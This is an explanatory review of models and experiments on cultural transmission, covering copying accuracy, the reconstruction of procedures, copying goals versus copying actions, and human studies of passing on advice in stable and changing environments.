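Enquist and colleagues found that, with only one parent per learner, a useful trait would have to lengthen people's lives by an implausible amount to give them enough time to pass it on. With p at 0.9, the trait must lengthen life by more than 11% to survive at all, and by 111% to stay at 90% of the population. For the 20-step recipe at 0.95 per step, people who knew it would have to live 2.8 times as long as everyone else.

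Rediscovery can't maintain the trait either, unless the trait is easy to discover. To keep it at 90% with p at 0.9, learners who failed to copy it would need a 47% chance of working it out alone. At that rate, nearly half the population would have the trait even if nobody copied. This is a problem for the common idea that animal traditions pass from mother to infant, as biologists have suggested for nut-cracking in chimpanzees.

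The step calculation is strict because it treats every error as fatal. If only ten of the 20 steps matter, a learner gets all ten right 60% of the time at 0.95 per step, and the recipe lasts. Teachers can also point out the important steps. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes a proposal that people pass on opaque technologies by deliberately guiding learners through the critical parts of a demonstration. But if the procedure is causally opaque, the teacher doesn't know which parts are critical either, and can only emphasize the parts they were taught to emphasize.

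Learners can also compare demonstrators one step at a time, whereas Enquist and colleagues' learners start afresh with each parent. Suppose a learner watches three people who all know the recipe, misreads each step 5% of the time, and goes with the majority at every step. Accuracy is then 0.993 per step and 0.86 for the whole recipe, compared with 0.95 and 0.36 with a single demonstrator. The learner doesn't need to understand the recipe. This calculation assumes that the misreadings are independent, and following the majority can't remove a mistake that all three demonstrators make.

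### From keeping procedures to building on them

People have little time to improve a procedure that soon disappears. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated this link by tracking all the traits in a population instead of individual learners. A population starts with two of ten simple traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, it invents one of the simple traits, combines two existing traits, modifies a trait or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear.

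Lewis and Laland found that a small change in fidelity could start cumulative culture. Combining traits contributed more than modifying them, and inventing traits from scratch seemed unimportant.

In Lewis and Laland's simulation, copying fidelity affects only the rate at which traits disappear. They justify this with earlier work showing that a trait's lifetime rises exponentially with copying accuracy. But in the main simulations the probabilities of the four events add up to one, so a population that loses traits less often must also create them more often. As long as all four events are possible, the number of traits tends to grow if fewer than half of the events are losses and to shrink if more than half are, which makes a sharp threshold less surprising. They also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and report that the results broadly agreed.

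Other models support the same conclusion. In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, Montrey and Shultz (2020) argue that cumulative culture probably depends far more on how reliably people preserve information than on how efficiently they refine it. They suggest that cumulative culture may be rare in other species because it requires accurate but specialised forms of social learning.

The copying accuracy needed for social learning to evolve depends partly on where a population starts. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85%, provided that social learning was already widespread. When most individuals began as individual learners, which is more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100%, because accurate copying is of little use when there is hardly anything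 to copy. The modellers acknowledge that they biased the simulations against social learning, so the gap between the two thresholds matters more than the exact figures.

Laboratory experiments give some support. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of participants who pass on paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes are more likely to improve them if they can use teaching or language. The review also reports that chains can improve a design without accurately understanding why it works, as long as people copy the successful versions.

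### What errors and luck contribute

Perfect copying would preserve the recipe forever but never improve it.

Suppose one copying error in a hundred improves the 20-step recipe. If learners copy each step correctly with probability 0.95, about one in 265 ends up with an improvement and no other error, compared with one in 605 at 0.99. The less accurate copiers therefore produce better recipes more than twice as often. But an improved recipe is just as hard to copy as the old one, so at 0.95, with two learners per person, it dies out too. It could survive at that accuracy only if each person who knew it had at least three learners.

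Chance differences in learning can also raise a population's average knowledge, even when good and bad luck cancel out within each generation. *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge* presents a mathematical model in which individuals learn from a parent, then from another adult, and then alone. By chance, some learn more than expected and others less. Those who know more are more likely to survive and have children, so they pass on their knowledge more often.

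If more knowledgeable adults have more children, children can learn from parents who know more than the average adult without having to judge anyone's knowledge. When all adults have 10 units of knowledge, every child learns from a parent with 10 units. Now suppose half the adults have 5 units and half have 15, and each adult's number of children is proportional to their knowledge. Three quarters of children then have a parent with 15 units, and children's parents have 12.5 units on average. This could be important for causally opaque procedures, whose benefits are hard to see.

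Luck helps more when transmission is accurate and parents pass on more of what they know, because lucky finds have to reach the next generation. Knowledge in the model has no upper limit. For something with an ideal form, such as the design of a tool, the same variation would probably speed up early progress but then make it harder to settle on the best version. The model also leaves out the fact that random changes fail more often than they succeed, which is another drawback of experimenting.

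### Small changes and large departures in programming contests

In the week-long MathWorks programming contests, copying was perfect and people made changes on purpose. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses 47,967 entries submitted between 1998 and 2012. On average, the best solution in a contest scored 40 times better than the first.

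Most participants stayed close to what already worked. Half of the entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the current leader, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least half of the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Even so, only about 6% of entries took the lead.

Miu and colleagues distinguish tweaks, which are small changes to the current leader, from leaps, which differ greatly from it.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
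|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 67–75% | 25–33% |
| Share of entries that took the lead | 94% | 6% |
| Average gain when an entry took the lead | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

The shares are calculated from the reported ratios of tweaks to leaps, which were between 2:1 and 3:1 among all entries and 16:1 among new leaders. The gains are on a scale that allows comparison between contests.

A tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead, but a successful leap gained about 11 times as much. Multiplying frequency by average gain suggests that leaps produced about 40% of the total improvement in the lead. Per attempt, leaps advanced the lead somewhat more than tweaks did. These estimates are rough because gains varied enormously and a leap probably takes longer to write than a tweak.

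Participants still had good reason to prefer tweaks, since most leaps failed and they had only a week. But the group lost little when a leap failed, because everyone could still use the leading program. Miu and colleagues conclude that organisations seeking radical innovation must tolerate a lot of failure. As in the refinement paradox, the best choice for one participant may not be the best for the group, though here the person who made an improvement at least got the lead.

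The contests also support Lewis and Laland's emphasis on combination. Ninety percent of entries drew directly on five or fewer earlier entries. But those entries also contained borrowed code, so the average entry had lines that first appeared in 49 different entries. Successful entries combined the work of 19 people on average, and even leaps often reused old code.

All this happened in a setting where entries could be copied exactly and every entry had a published score. A cook who radically changes a recipe may find it harder to get the old one back, and she has to judge the result herself.

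### When a lost procedure can be rebuilt

Accuracy matters less if learners can work out the missing parts. Whether they can do this depends mostly on when they find out that something is wrong. Suppose each of the 20 steps has four options, only one of which is right. There are then 4²⁰, or about 10¹², possible sequences. A learner who sees only whether the final result works would have to try half of them on average, which would take about 1.5 billion years at one batch a day.

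If the learner can tell immediately whether each step is right, it can work out the steps one by one. Finding the right option among four takes 2.5 trials on average, so the whole procedure takes about 50. The table gives the cases in between.

| When the learner gets feedback | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| After every step | 50 |
| After every 2 steps | 85 |
| After every 5 steps | 2,050 |
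| After every 10 steps | about 1 million |
| Only at the end | about 550 billion |

So how hard a procedure is to rebuild depends far more on its longest stretch without feedback than on its length. Cooks could therefore rediscover how to make good dough, but not how to prevent pellagra.

In 2011, Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn distinguished copying actions from copying results by modelling social learning as a search for good behaviour, in which copied information narrows where to look. Someone who copies a result knows what to aim for but still has to find the actions that produce it, while someone who copies actions starts the search close to those actions. In the example above, a learner who knows what the result of each step should look like can rebuild the procedure in about 50 trials, but knowing only what the finished product looks like is almost useless without some of the actions.

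However, even a learner who gets feedback only at the end can find the right sequence by starting from a slightly wrong copy. If one of the 20 steps is wrong, there are only 60 single changes to try, three at each step, and the learner finds the right one after about 30 trials on average. When each step has a 0.95 chance of being copied correctly, 74% of copies have at most one wrong step. If learners repair single errors, the share who end up with a working recipe therefore rises from 36% to 74%. With two learners per person, the recipe now lasts, and the longest procedure that can last rises from 13 steps to 33.

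Trial and error also helps when the copy is perfect but conditions have changed. Truskanov and Prat argued in 2018 that copying with some trial and error is more robust than exact copying in a variable world. Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 4% chance of needing a different option for the learner, for example because the grain is older or the lime weaker. Even a perfect copy then works only 44% of the time. If people abandon a recipe that fails, and two learners try to learn from each person who knows it, the recipe dies out. If learners can fix one step, they succeed 81% of the time and the recipe lasts.

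Truskanov and Prat's argument is strongest for skills with quick, visible results because, like critical social learning, it depends on learners being able to see and survive their failures. Where results are slow or hidden, experimenting only adds errors, and exact copying is still better unless conditions vary so much that the old procedure is no longer a good guide.

### Telling copying from reconstruction

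If learners can rebuild a procedure, a stable tradition does not prove that they copy accurately. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, used a formal model to interpret experiments in which chimpanzees and other animals passed behaviour along a chain. They concluded that imitation may well explain how a behaviour spreads but is not faithful enough to explain why it stays the same. Something else must keep it stable, possibly reconstruction, in which learners combine what they saw with background knowledge and the situation to work out how the behaviour should go. People who share background knowledge may arrive at the same behaviour even if none of them copies exactly.

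In *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021) distinguished copying from reconstruction by having the demonstrator behave unusually for a reason that didn't apply to the learner. A tennis coach, for instance, slows down and exaggerates a serve so that a beginner can follow it. A beginner who copies the serve will also serve slowly, while one who reconstructs it will serve more as the coach would in a match.

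Strachan and colleagues tested this with a 12-note melody on four drums. They filmed a musician practising it, performing it with style for an audience and demonstrating it to a learner. He exaggerated the difference between long and short intervals in both the performance and the demonstration. He kept roughly his normal tempo in the performance but slowed down in the demonstration. The participants, 32 non-musicians, watched the practice version twice, then half learned from the performance and half from the demonstration. After each viewing they played the melody back, with no instruction to reproduce the timing, until they had got the notes right ten times in a row.

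The researchers then checked whether each participant's timing was closer to the practice version or to the version they had learned from. People who learned from the slow demonstration tended to copy its tempo. Those who learned from the faster performance matched its timing about as well, so the first group's slow playing wasn't just a preference. In both groups, however, the rhythm (the relative lengths of the intervals) was closer to the practice version, as if participants had removed the musician's exaggerations.

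Another possible explanation for the rhythm result is that participants remembered and copied the practice version, which they had all seen. Strachan and colleagues reasoned that this memory should fade with more viewings of the other video, but found no such effect. With only 32 participants, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect. All the learners also saw the same musician, with a single video for each situation, so some of the results may reflect those particular recordings.

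Still, the same people seem to have copied the tempo and reconstructed the rhythm while learning one short melody. Counting how many learners are copiers would not show this. For a long procedure, it is more useful to ask which steps people copy and which they work out, because learners don't need to copy a step accurately if they can reliably reconstruct it.

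## A model of copying actions and copying goals

People can often reconstruct a step in a procedure if they know what it is meant to achieve. Rogers' copiers don't know what their actions are for, so a shock can leave them with an action that no longer works. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman therefore added a third type of learner to the model that copies what the demonstrator achieved but finds its own way to achieve it.

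### An outcome between the action and the payoff

In the version of Rogers' model that Giuliano and Nunn use, an action is either right or wrong. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman add outcomes between actions and payoffs. Each person chooses one of two actions, the action produces one of two outcomes, and the payoff depends only on the outcome. The good outcome always has a payoff of β and the bad one −β. The state of the world determines which action produces the good outcome. As before, a shock redraws the state with probability Δ in each generation.

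Rogers' two types, individual learners and action copiers, behave as before. The new goal copiers look at the outcome that a random member of the previous generation achieved and find the action that produces it now. This reduces their payoff by λ.

Suppose a demonstrator used the first action and got the good outcome, and then a shock reversed the links. An action copier uses the first action too and gets −β. A goal copier aims for the good outcome, works out that the second action now produces it, and gets β − λ.

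Roberts-Gaal and Cushman give the example of a baker making sourdough at a higher altitude. She can adjust the heat or the baking time more easily if she knows what texture to aim for and roughly how the process works than if she has only memorised a recipe.

Both the individual learner and the goal copier have to find out which action works now. The individual learner must also discover which outcome is worth pursuing, while the goal copier learns that from the demonstrator. So λ is smaller than κ only if it is easier to recognize other people's goals than to discover which outcomes are worth pursuing. That seems plausible for a craft with many possible products, but less so for baking bread, where one bite is enough to tell good from bad.

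### When copying the goal is worth λ

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman simulated goal copiers and gave no formula for the copiers' payoff. The calculations in the rest of this section follow from their assumptions but do not appear in their paper.

Let V be the demonstrators' average payoff before subtracting κ or λ. A copier takes over what a demonstrator achieved, not the effort behind it, so the demonstrator's κ or λ doesn't matter to the copier.

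An action copier gets V on average if no shock has occurred since the demonstrator acted and, as in Rogers' model, zero on average otherwise. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − Δ)V. A goal copier achieves the demonstrator's outcome with or without a shock and earns V − λ. Action copying is better when

ΔV < λ.

The left side is an action copier's average loss from shocks, and the right side is what a goal copier gives up to avoid that loss. With V = 1 and λ = 0.3, the two are equal when Δ is 0.3. If shocks come in 10% of generations, action copiers earn 0.9 and goal copiers earn 0.7. If they come in 50%, action copiers earn 0.5 and goal copiers still earn 0.7.

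The switch to goal copying happens at a higher Δ when demonstrators do less well. If only 80% of them achieve the good outcome and β is 1, V is 0.6 and goal copying isn't worthwhile until Δ reaches 0.5. If V is below λ, goal copying is never worthwhile, however often the world changes, because it preserves too little value.

### More change, more goal copiers

The simulations used the population of 120 described earlier. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman ran each combination of Δ, κ and λ for 2,500 generations, then recorded how common each type was over the next 2,500. Every newborn had a 5% chance of mutation, so no type could disappear for good.

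The analysis focused on κ = 0.4, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. As shocks became more frequent, action copiers declined until only mutation kept them in the population. Individual learners became more common, as Rogers' model would suggest, but so did goal copiers. When λ was small compared with κ, goal copiers gained more from the extra volatility and individual learners gained less.

In this model, with κ at 0.4 and λ at 0.3, social learners remained common at every rate of change, whereas in Rogers' model frequent change drives them out. They were mostly action copiers when shocks were rare and almost all goal copiers when shocks were frequent. Goal copiers could outnumber individual learners even when the state was redrawn in nearly every generation.

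Immunity to the latest shock keeps a goal copier's payoff from falling but doesn't raise it, so it is only part of the explanation. The other part is who is available to copy. With β = 1 and κ = 0.4, everyone in Rogers' mix of action copiers and individual learners gets a payoff of 0.6. The table shows what a single goal copier would get on entering that mix.

| Chance of a shock (Δ) | Action copiers in the mix | Demonstrators' average payoff (V) | Goal copier earns if λ = 0.3 | Goal copier earns if λ = 0.1 |
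|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 or more | none | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When shocks are frequent, individual learners replace action copiers. Individual learners are always right, so a random demonstrator becomes more reliable. Goal copiers get the full benefit of this, but action copiers don't, because the next shock makes the copied action worthless.

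The newcomer does better than the residents when Δ is above λ/(β − κ + λ). With β = 1 and κ = 0.4, this threshold is about 0.14 when λ is 0.1, 0.25 when λ is 0.2 and 0.33 when λ is 0.3. The last figure is a little higher than the 0.3 calculated above because some demonstrators in Rogers' mix are wrong, so V is below 1.

The direction of the trends in the simulations is more trustworthy than the exact proportions. Each generation replaces only one agent, so 2,500 generations replace a population of 120 only about 21 times over. Small differences in payoff also have little effect on selection. Under the standard form of the rule that Roberts-Gaal and Cushman used to turn payoffs into chances of reproducing, an agent that earns 0.1 more is only about 11% more likely to reproduce. A type can therefore remain common for a long time even if it does slightly worse than another.

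They predict from the model that a history of moderate change should make real cultures more inclined to copy goals than a history of stability would. They suggest testing this with historical climate data, and Roberts-Gaal and colleagues later tested a related prediction in an online fishing experiment.

### Which costs let one type take over

The rate of change has little effect for some combinations of κ and λ. This table gives the simulation outcomes, with explanations derived from the payoffs.

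| Costs | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| κ close to zero | Individual learners dominate | They are always right and give up almost nothing |
| λ close to zero, κ clearly higher | Goal copiers dominate | They avoid most of the damage from shocks almost for free |
| κ and λ both as large as β | Action copiers dominate | The other types lose everything they gain |
| λ higher than κ | Action copiers and individual learners, as in Rogers' model | A goal copier earns at most β − λ, which is less than β − κ |
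| λ lower than κ, both moderate | The mix depends on Δ | Neither cost is decisive |

When κ and λ are both as large as β, nearly everyone is an action copier, but the average payoff is close to zero.

The model assumes that inferring a goal takes effort and copying an action takes none. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman give two reasons to doubt this in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*. First, people seem to register what others think and want without much effort, even when it is irrelevant to their own task. Second, other primates mostly copy goals, while accurate copying of actions is distinctively human, which would be surprising if copying actions were easier.

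If people find goal copying mentally demanding, they should do more of it when more is at stake. Levy and colleagues multiplied the rewards in a learning task by ten and found no such effect. But their participants already knew how actions led to outcomes and only had to infer which outcome the demonstrator wanted. The result is therefore weak evidence about λ when the learner must also work out how the world operates, which would be most of the work in learning the maize recipe.

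### Achieving the wrong goal

Copying a goal protects a learner only from shocks that happen after the demonstrator acted. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman trace this through three generations, in which an individual learner finds the right action, an action copier copies it, and a goal copier learns from the action copier. If a shock reverses the links between actions and outcomes just before the goal copier acts, the goal copier has already seen the good outcome and can still achieve it. If the reversal comes one generation earlier, the action copier gets the bad outcome and the goal copier skilfully reproduces it.

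This shows how simple the model's definition of a goal is. Its goal copier treats whatever the demonstrator got as what the demonstrator wanted. A person who saw a cook's disappointment at her gritty, crumbling dough would not conclude that she had been aiming for it. Learners who could tell failure from success would do better than the simulated goal copiers. On the other hand, learners in the model can see every part of the outcome that affects the payoff, whereas a person watching someone follow the maize recipe cannot see that it protects against pellagra.

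Roberts-Gaal and Cushman conclude that individual learners must be present for either kind of copying to succeed. A short calculation shows where the need comes from. Let i be the share of individual learners and a the share of action copiers, with goal copiers making up the rest. Individual learners achieve β, action copiers keep (1 − Δ)V of what the previous generation achieved, and goal copiers keep all of it. The average settles at

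V = βi / (i + aΔ).

If there are no individual learners, V shrinks by a fraction aΔ in every generation. With 10% action copiers and a shock in 30% of generations, V falls by 3% per generation, so the average payoff halves in about 23 generations. If there are no action copiers either, V stays constant. A population of goal copiers who all have the right goal would keep that goal forever, because in this model goals are copied without error and the right goal never changes.

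Action copiers introduce mistakes, and individual learners correct them. Even a few action copiers can introduce many mistakes that need correcting. Suppose that β = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ = 0.3, and that mutation keeps action copiers at 2% of the population. Individual learners and goal copiers then do equally well when individual learners make up 9% of the population if Δ is 0.5, and 18% if there is a shock in every generation.

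Rogers' result then holds again, because goal copiers get the same β − κ as individual learners. Goal copiers could replace the individual learners and raise the average to β − λ, or 0.7 instead of 0.6, only if action copiers died out.

### Changed means and changed values

Every shock in the model changes which action leads to which outcome, while the value of each outcome stays fixed. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman call this an important limitation, because a goal copier would have no way of noticing that the outcome its demonstrator pursued had since lost its value.

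The maize cook faces a change of means when she runs out of lime and a change of values when her family switches to a diet of fish and potatoes.

Suppose shocks to the means occur with probability m per generation and shocks to the values with probability v. After a shock to the values, a coin toss decides which outcome is good, and individual learners can still find it. An action copier now earns (1 − m)(1 − v)V on average, because either shock makes the copied action worthless. A goal copier earns (1 − v)V − λ. The table uses V = 1, λ = 0.3 and κ = 0.4.

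| What changes | Action copier | Goal copier | Individual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, in half of generations | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Values, in half of generations | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Means and values, each in half of generations | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When only the values change, a goal copier does exactly as badly as an action copier and also bears λ. With these numbers, goal copying is no better than individual learning once values change in 10% of generations. Frequent environmental change therefore favors goal copying only if the means change while what people want from them stays fairly constant.

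Before their experiment, Levy and colleagues ran simulations in which the values did change. A learner chose among boats that caught different fish, and watched a mentor who always knew which fish was valuable. Each boat's usual catch stayed the same. An imitator gradually built up a preference for the mentor's choices. A goal copier clearly outperformed it only when the valuable fish changed every five to ten rounds. The imitator had time to learn the right choices when changes were less frequent, and neither strategy was reliable when they were more frequent.

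Goal copying could help here because the mentor's information was always current, and because the available boats varied, so the learner often couldn't repeat the mentor's choice. In the evolutionary model, a goal copier observes one person from the previous generation, once. When the values of outcomes change, a learner needs either a demonstrator who has noticed the change or its own experience of the new values.

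In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated agents searched a grid with four reward sites for ten rounds alongside an expert, then ten alone. In one version, two of the sites swapped values when the expert left. Nearly all the agents did worse at first. Those that had built an internal map of which moves led where then recovered, because they kept collecting rewards and could plan new routes to the better sites.

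The performance of one type, which followed the expert's movements and had no map, collapsed after the swap. It also collapsed when the expert left and nothing else changed, so the swap was not the main cause. None of the agents inferred goals, so the simulations suggest how a learner might recover from changed values, but not whether a goal copier would recover faster.

### Copying the program behind a behaviour

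In the model, a learner can copy either a particular action or just an outcome, but much of what people learn from one another lies in between. Kleiman-Weiner, Sosa and colleagues (2020), in *Downloading Culture.zip*, propose that a learner watches a sequence of actions and infers the program that generated it, a general procedure such as "cut down a tree, then hollow out the inside". Someone who has learned this procedure can use an axe instead of a saw, which a strict action copier can't, and doesn't have to work out how to build a canoe from seeing a finished one.

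Watching the process helps because many programs give the same product. Suppose someone turns the list 5, 3, 4, 1 into 1, 3, 4, 5. They may have sorted the numbers or swapped the first and the last. An observer who sees them repeatedly swap neighbouring numbers that are out of order can tell that they are sorting, and can then sort any other list.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a formal model in which the learner compares all the programs that could have produced what it saw. The learner initially treats shorter programs as more probable. It also gives more weight to programs that could have produced few other things. In simulations, learners that saw each step identified the right program from fewer examples than learners that saw only finished products.

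They then tested people by showing them animations of a craftsman making bead necklaces. Everyone saw the same finished necklaces, but the craftsman placed the beads either from left to right or from both ends towards the middle. In one experiment, 145 participants judged whether new necklaces would be acceptable in the craftsman's culture. Those who had watched him work from the ends inwards were more inclined to accept symmetrical necklaces, and those who had watched him work from left to right were more inclined to accept repeating patterns. Pure goal copiers in both groups would have judged alike, because the finished necklaces were identical, and pure action copiers would have had no basis for judging a new necklace.

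In another experiment, 46 people made necklaces of their own. Those who had seen the inward method used it more often and produced more symmetrical designs. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who copies the placing method and puts down beads in matching pairs will make a symmetrical necklace without inferring any rule.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, applied the idea to AI systems that predict what people and other agents will do next. A language model writes short computer programs that could explain the behaviour so far, and the system gives more weight to those that fit it. Their method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included a system trained to reproduce actions and one that inferred goals and beliefs. In one of the two test environments, Jha and colleagues generated the training behaviour from ten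 hand-written programs, which suits a method that looks for programs. But the method also did well on behaviour that came from people and from other language models. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether a learner would do well to adopt the behaviour their method predicts.

How well a copied program works when the available means change depends on how general the learner makes it. After watching the same cook prepare maize, one newcomer might infer "heat the grain in lime water", another "heat it in something alkaline" and a third "soften it somehow". Where there is no lime, the first can't follow the program. The second can use wood ash and keep the protection against pellagra without knowing about it. The third may lose that protection by softening the grain without anything alkaline.

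## Two experiments on people in changing environments

If the means to a goal keep changing, passing on the goal should be more useful than passing on the actions. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues tested this prediction of the goal-copying model on 1,093 people, who played an online fishing game and left written advice for later players.

### Passing on advice about fishing

Participants fished 12 times. Each time they chose between two of the game's four baits and saw which of two kinds of fish they had caught. Each bait caught one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%. The researchers treated one kind of fish as better and measured performance by how often people chose the bait that usually caught it. After the last catch, participants saw the advice they had started with and could edit it for someone in the next generation.

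Twelve small cultures each had six generations of about 15 people. In half of the cultures, every bait kept its usual catch throughout. In the other half, the baits' usual catches reversed with each new generation. Which fish was better never changed.

The researchers gave each person in the first generation one of two messages, naming either the best bait or the best fish. Later participants received a message from the previous generation of their own culture. The researchers were more likely to pass on messages from writers who had performed better.

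Roberts-Gaal and colleagues wanted to know whether selection among messages could shift advice from baits to fish without anyone planning it. People who knew that the baits would change might make this shift deliberately, so the researchers didn't tell participants that the baits could change between generations or that better performers' advice was more likely to survive. They also hid which fish was better. Each catch fetched a market price, which made the game more engaging but didn't indicate which bait was best.

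So nobody could discover the better fish just by fishing. They had to read its name in the advice, or guess it from what the recommended bait caught. That guess would be wrong if the baits had changed since the advice was written.

| Messages in the final generation | Stable cultures | Variable cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Named a bait | 95.5% | 79.8% |
| Named a fish | 23.6% | 78.7% |

As predicted, advice in the stable cultures was mostly about bait, and advice in the variable cultures mentioned fish much more often. But most messages in the variable cultures still named a bait, which the researchers hadn't expected. The percentages imply that at least 58% of all messages in the variable cultures mentioned both bait and fish.

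Of the variable cultures' messages about bait, 68% described how to catch the valuable fish rather than just recommending a bait. One participant wrote that a bait called Zigu consistently caught Addish fish. This was sensible advice as far as the writer could tell, because the baits never changed during one person's game, but it was wrong by the time anyone read it.

A reader who knew which fish to aim for could recover from this mistake quickly. Suppose she is 90% sure that the advice about Zigu is right. If Zigu then catches the other fish, she should think the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong. After a second such catch, she should be 90% sure that it is wrong. A reader whose message is only "use Zigu" cannot notice the problem.

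Performance rose over the generations only in the stable cultures. There, the odds of choosing the correct bait grew by an estimated 8.5% per generation, enough to take a culture from 60% correct choices in the first generation to 69% in the sixth. The estimate for the variable cultures was 3.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the published margins of error are so wide that the gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives much better evidence that change affected what people wrote than that it affected how well they fished.

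### How much of this was selection?

A modest advantage could have produced these messages. Suppose half of the first messages named a fish, nobody edited them, and people who received such a message chose the right bait 1.3 times as often as everyone else. The odds of a message naming a fish would then grow by a factor of 1.3 each generation. After five rounds of selection, 79% of messages would name a fish, about the same share as in the variable cultures.

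But people did edit their messages, and some could have discovered the change themselves. A participant who read that Zigu catches Addish, and then saw it catch the other fish, had good reason to distrust advice about bait. She might have written about fish instead, even though the researchers had told her nothing. To separate selection from this kind of editing, researchers could run the same game but pass messages on at random. If fish still became a common subject in the variable cultures, selection could not be the explanation.

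The selection was also artificial, because the researchers knew who had performed well and chose messages accordingly, while the participants could not judge their own success. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory often know how well their actions work and may shape their advice on purpose.

The value of the fish never changed, so the experiment did not test what happens when goals go out of date. It also compared only the two extremes, baits that never changed and baits that reversed every generation. In the model, even a shock in every generation would leave the world unchanged half of the time. Testing the model's more specific prediction, that goal copying takes over once change passes a certain rate, would require intermediate rates of change.

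Learners can select only from the advice that earlier people chose to write. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* describes a game in which 480 people fed coloured nutrients to nine plants and passed on instructions. The best solution was to give each plant one dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient. When all the plants were grey, scores rose over four generations. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the plants, which cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores showed no clear rise. Participants could see earlier players' scores and usually chose to learn from the highest scorer, but this didn't help much when so many players had tried the same appealing idea.

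Advice can also be a general rule. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, asked 400 people to assign eight guests to eight rooms without knowing the guests' preferences. Some inherited a complete arrangement from an earlier player, and others a rule about which two guests should be neighbours. In ten attempts, those with a rule tried 9.2 different arrangements on average, compared with 7.8 for those with a complete arrangement. Both groups ended with higher scores than people who received no advice, and the difference between their final scores was too small to be reliable. The guests' preferences stayed the same in this experiment, but the extra exploration would probably be useful if they changed.

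### Choosing a colour when the world switches

*The experimental evolution of human culture* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2022) studied what people do with the social information they receive, to test the idea that human culture is an adaptation to an unstable environment. Human brains grew greatly over the past two million years, when the climate was unusually changeable, and culture can change faster than genes. But in models like Rogers', rapid change favours individual learning over copying, and some of the climate swings were very rapid. In the warm period before the last ice age, temperatures fell by up to 15°C and recovered within as little as 70 years. Copying might still have been useful at such times if people were selective about when to do it.

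The researchers ran 180 evolutionary simulations in which a total of 4,800 real people made the decisions. Each simulation had 40 generations of 40 individuals. The world was either blue or yellow, and it switched color every ten generations.

Individual learners saw 80 dots for one second and had to say which colour was more common. The more common colour always matched the state of the world, and people in a pilot study got it right more than 95% of the time. Social learners saw earlier participants' choices rather than the dots. A simulated gene determined which kind of learner each individual was. Participants didn't find out whether their choices were right.

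Individuals who chose correctly had more offspring, and learning individually lowered their score. An individual learner who was right 95% of the time scored 0.95 on average. A social learner who was right with probability *a* scored 0.09 + 1.6*a* on average, which is higher than 0.95 when *a* is above about 0.54. Everyone began as an individual learner, and each newborn had a 10% chance of a mutation, so neither type could disappear for good.

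The five conditions differed in what social learners could see. In two of them, social learners could also look at the dots before choosing. Looking slightly reduced their earnings and lowered their reproductive score by the same amount as it did for individual learners. In every condition except the one where social learners saw only one person's choice, the researchers told participants that the world could change, but not when. The accuracy figures below exclude social learners who looked at the dots.

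| What social learners saw | Right just after a switch | Right one generation later | Right just before the next switch | Fall in share of social learners after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 29% | 51% | 70% | 16 points |
| 40 choices from the last generation | 11% | 18% | 90% | 46 points |
| 120 choices from the last three generations | 11% | 15% | 89% | 46 points |
| 40 choices, with the option of seeing the dots | 19% | 44% | 93% | 34 points |
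| 120 choices, with the option of seeing the dots | 21% | 34% | 93% | 36 points |

Seeing more of other people's choices made participants more accurate while the world was stable and less accurate just after it switched, mainly because most of them followed the majority very closely. The curve that Morgan and colleagues fitted to the 40-choice condition implies that a typical participant who saw 60% of others choose blue would choose blue about 92% of the time, compared with 65% under the majority-of-three rule described earlier.

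Older information slowed the recovery further. People who saw three generations of choices gave the oldest generation almost as much weight as the newest, and the middle one much less. The screen listed the oldest choices first, so people may have paid most attention to the beginning and end of the list.

### How far people adjusted

Two generations after a switch, accuracy in the 40-choice condition had risen from 18% to 68%. Much of this recovery came from natural selection. Social learners did so badly that individual learners grew from about a quarter of the population to nearly three quarters in that time. Once most people were choosing the right colour, following the majority helped the remaining social learners too. The researchers had deliberately made selection strong, so a real population would take far longer to change this way.

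People also changed how they learned, but only after a delay. Just after a switch, a typical social learner looked at the dots 1 or 2% of the time. One generation later, this rose to 15% for those who saw 40 choices. For those who saw 120, it peaked at 11% two to three generations after the switch.

The delay arose because the first people to face the new environment saw choices made in the old one, and those choices still agreed with one another. The next generation could see that agreement had weakened and take this as a sign that the environment had changed. Agreement had weakened because some people had looked at the dots or gone against the majority, so these social learners depended on others to reveal the change. The critical social learners in earlier models instead test the copied behaviour themselves.

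Some people went against the majority without looking at the dots. This was most common among people who saw 120 choices, two generations after a switch. A typical participant then did it about 22% of the time, compared with 4% or less in stable periods. These people could see one colour becoming more popular and chose it, expecting the trend to continue.

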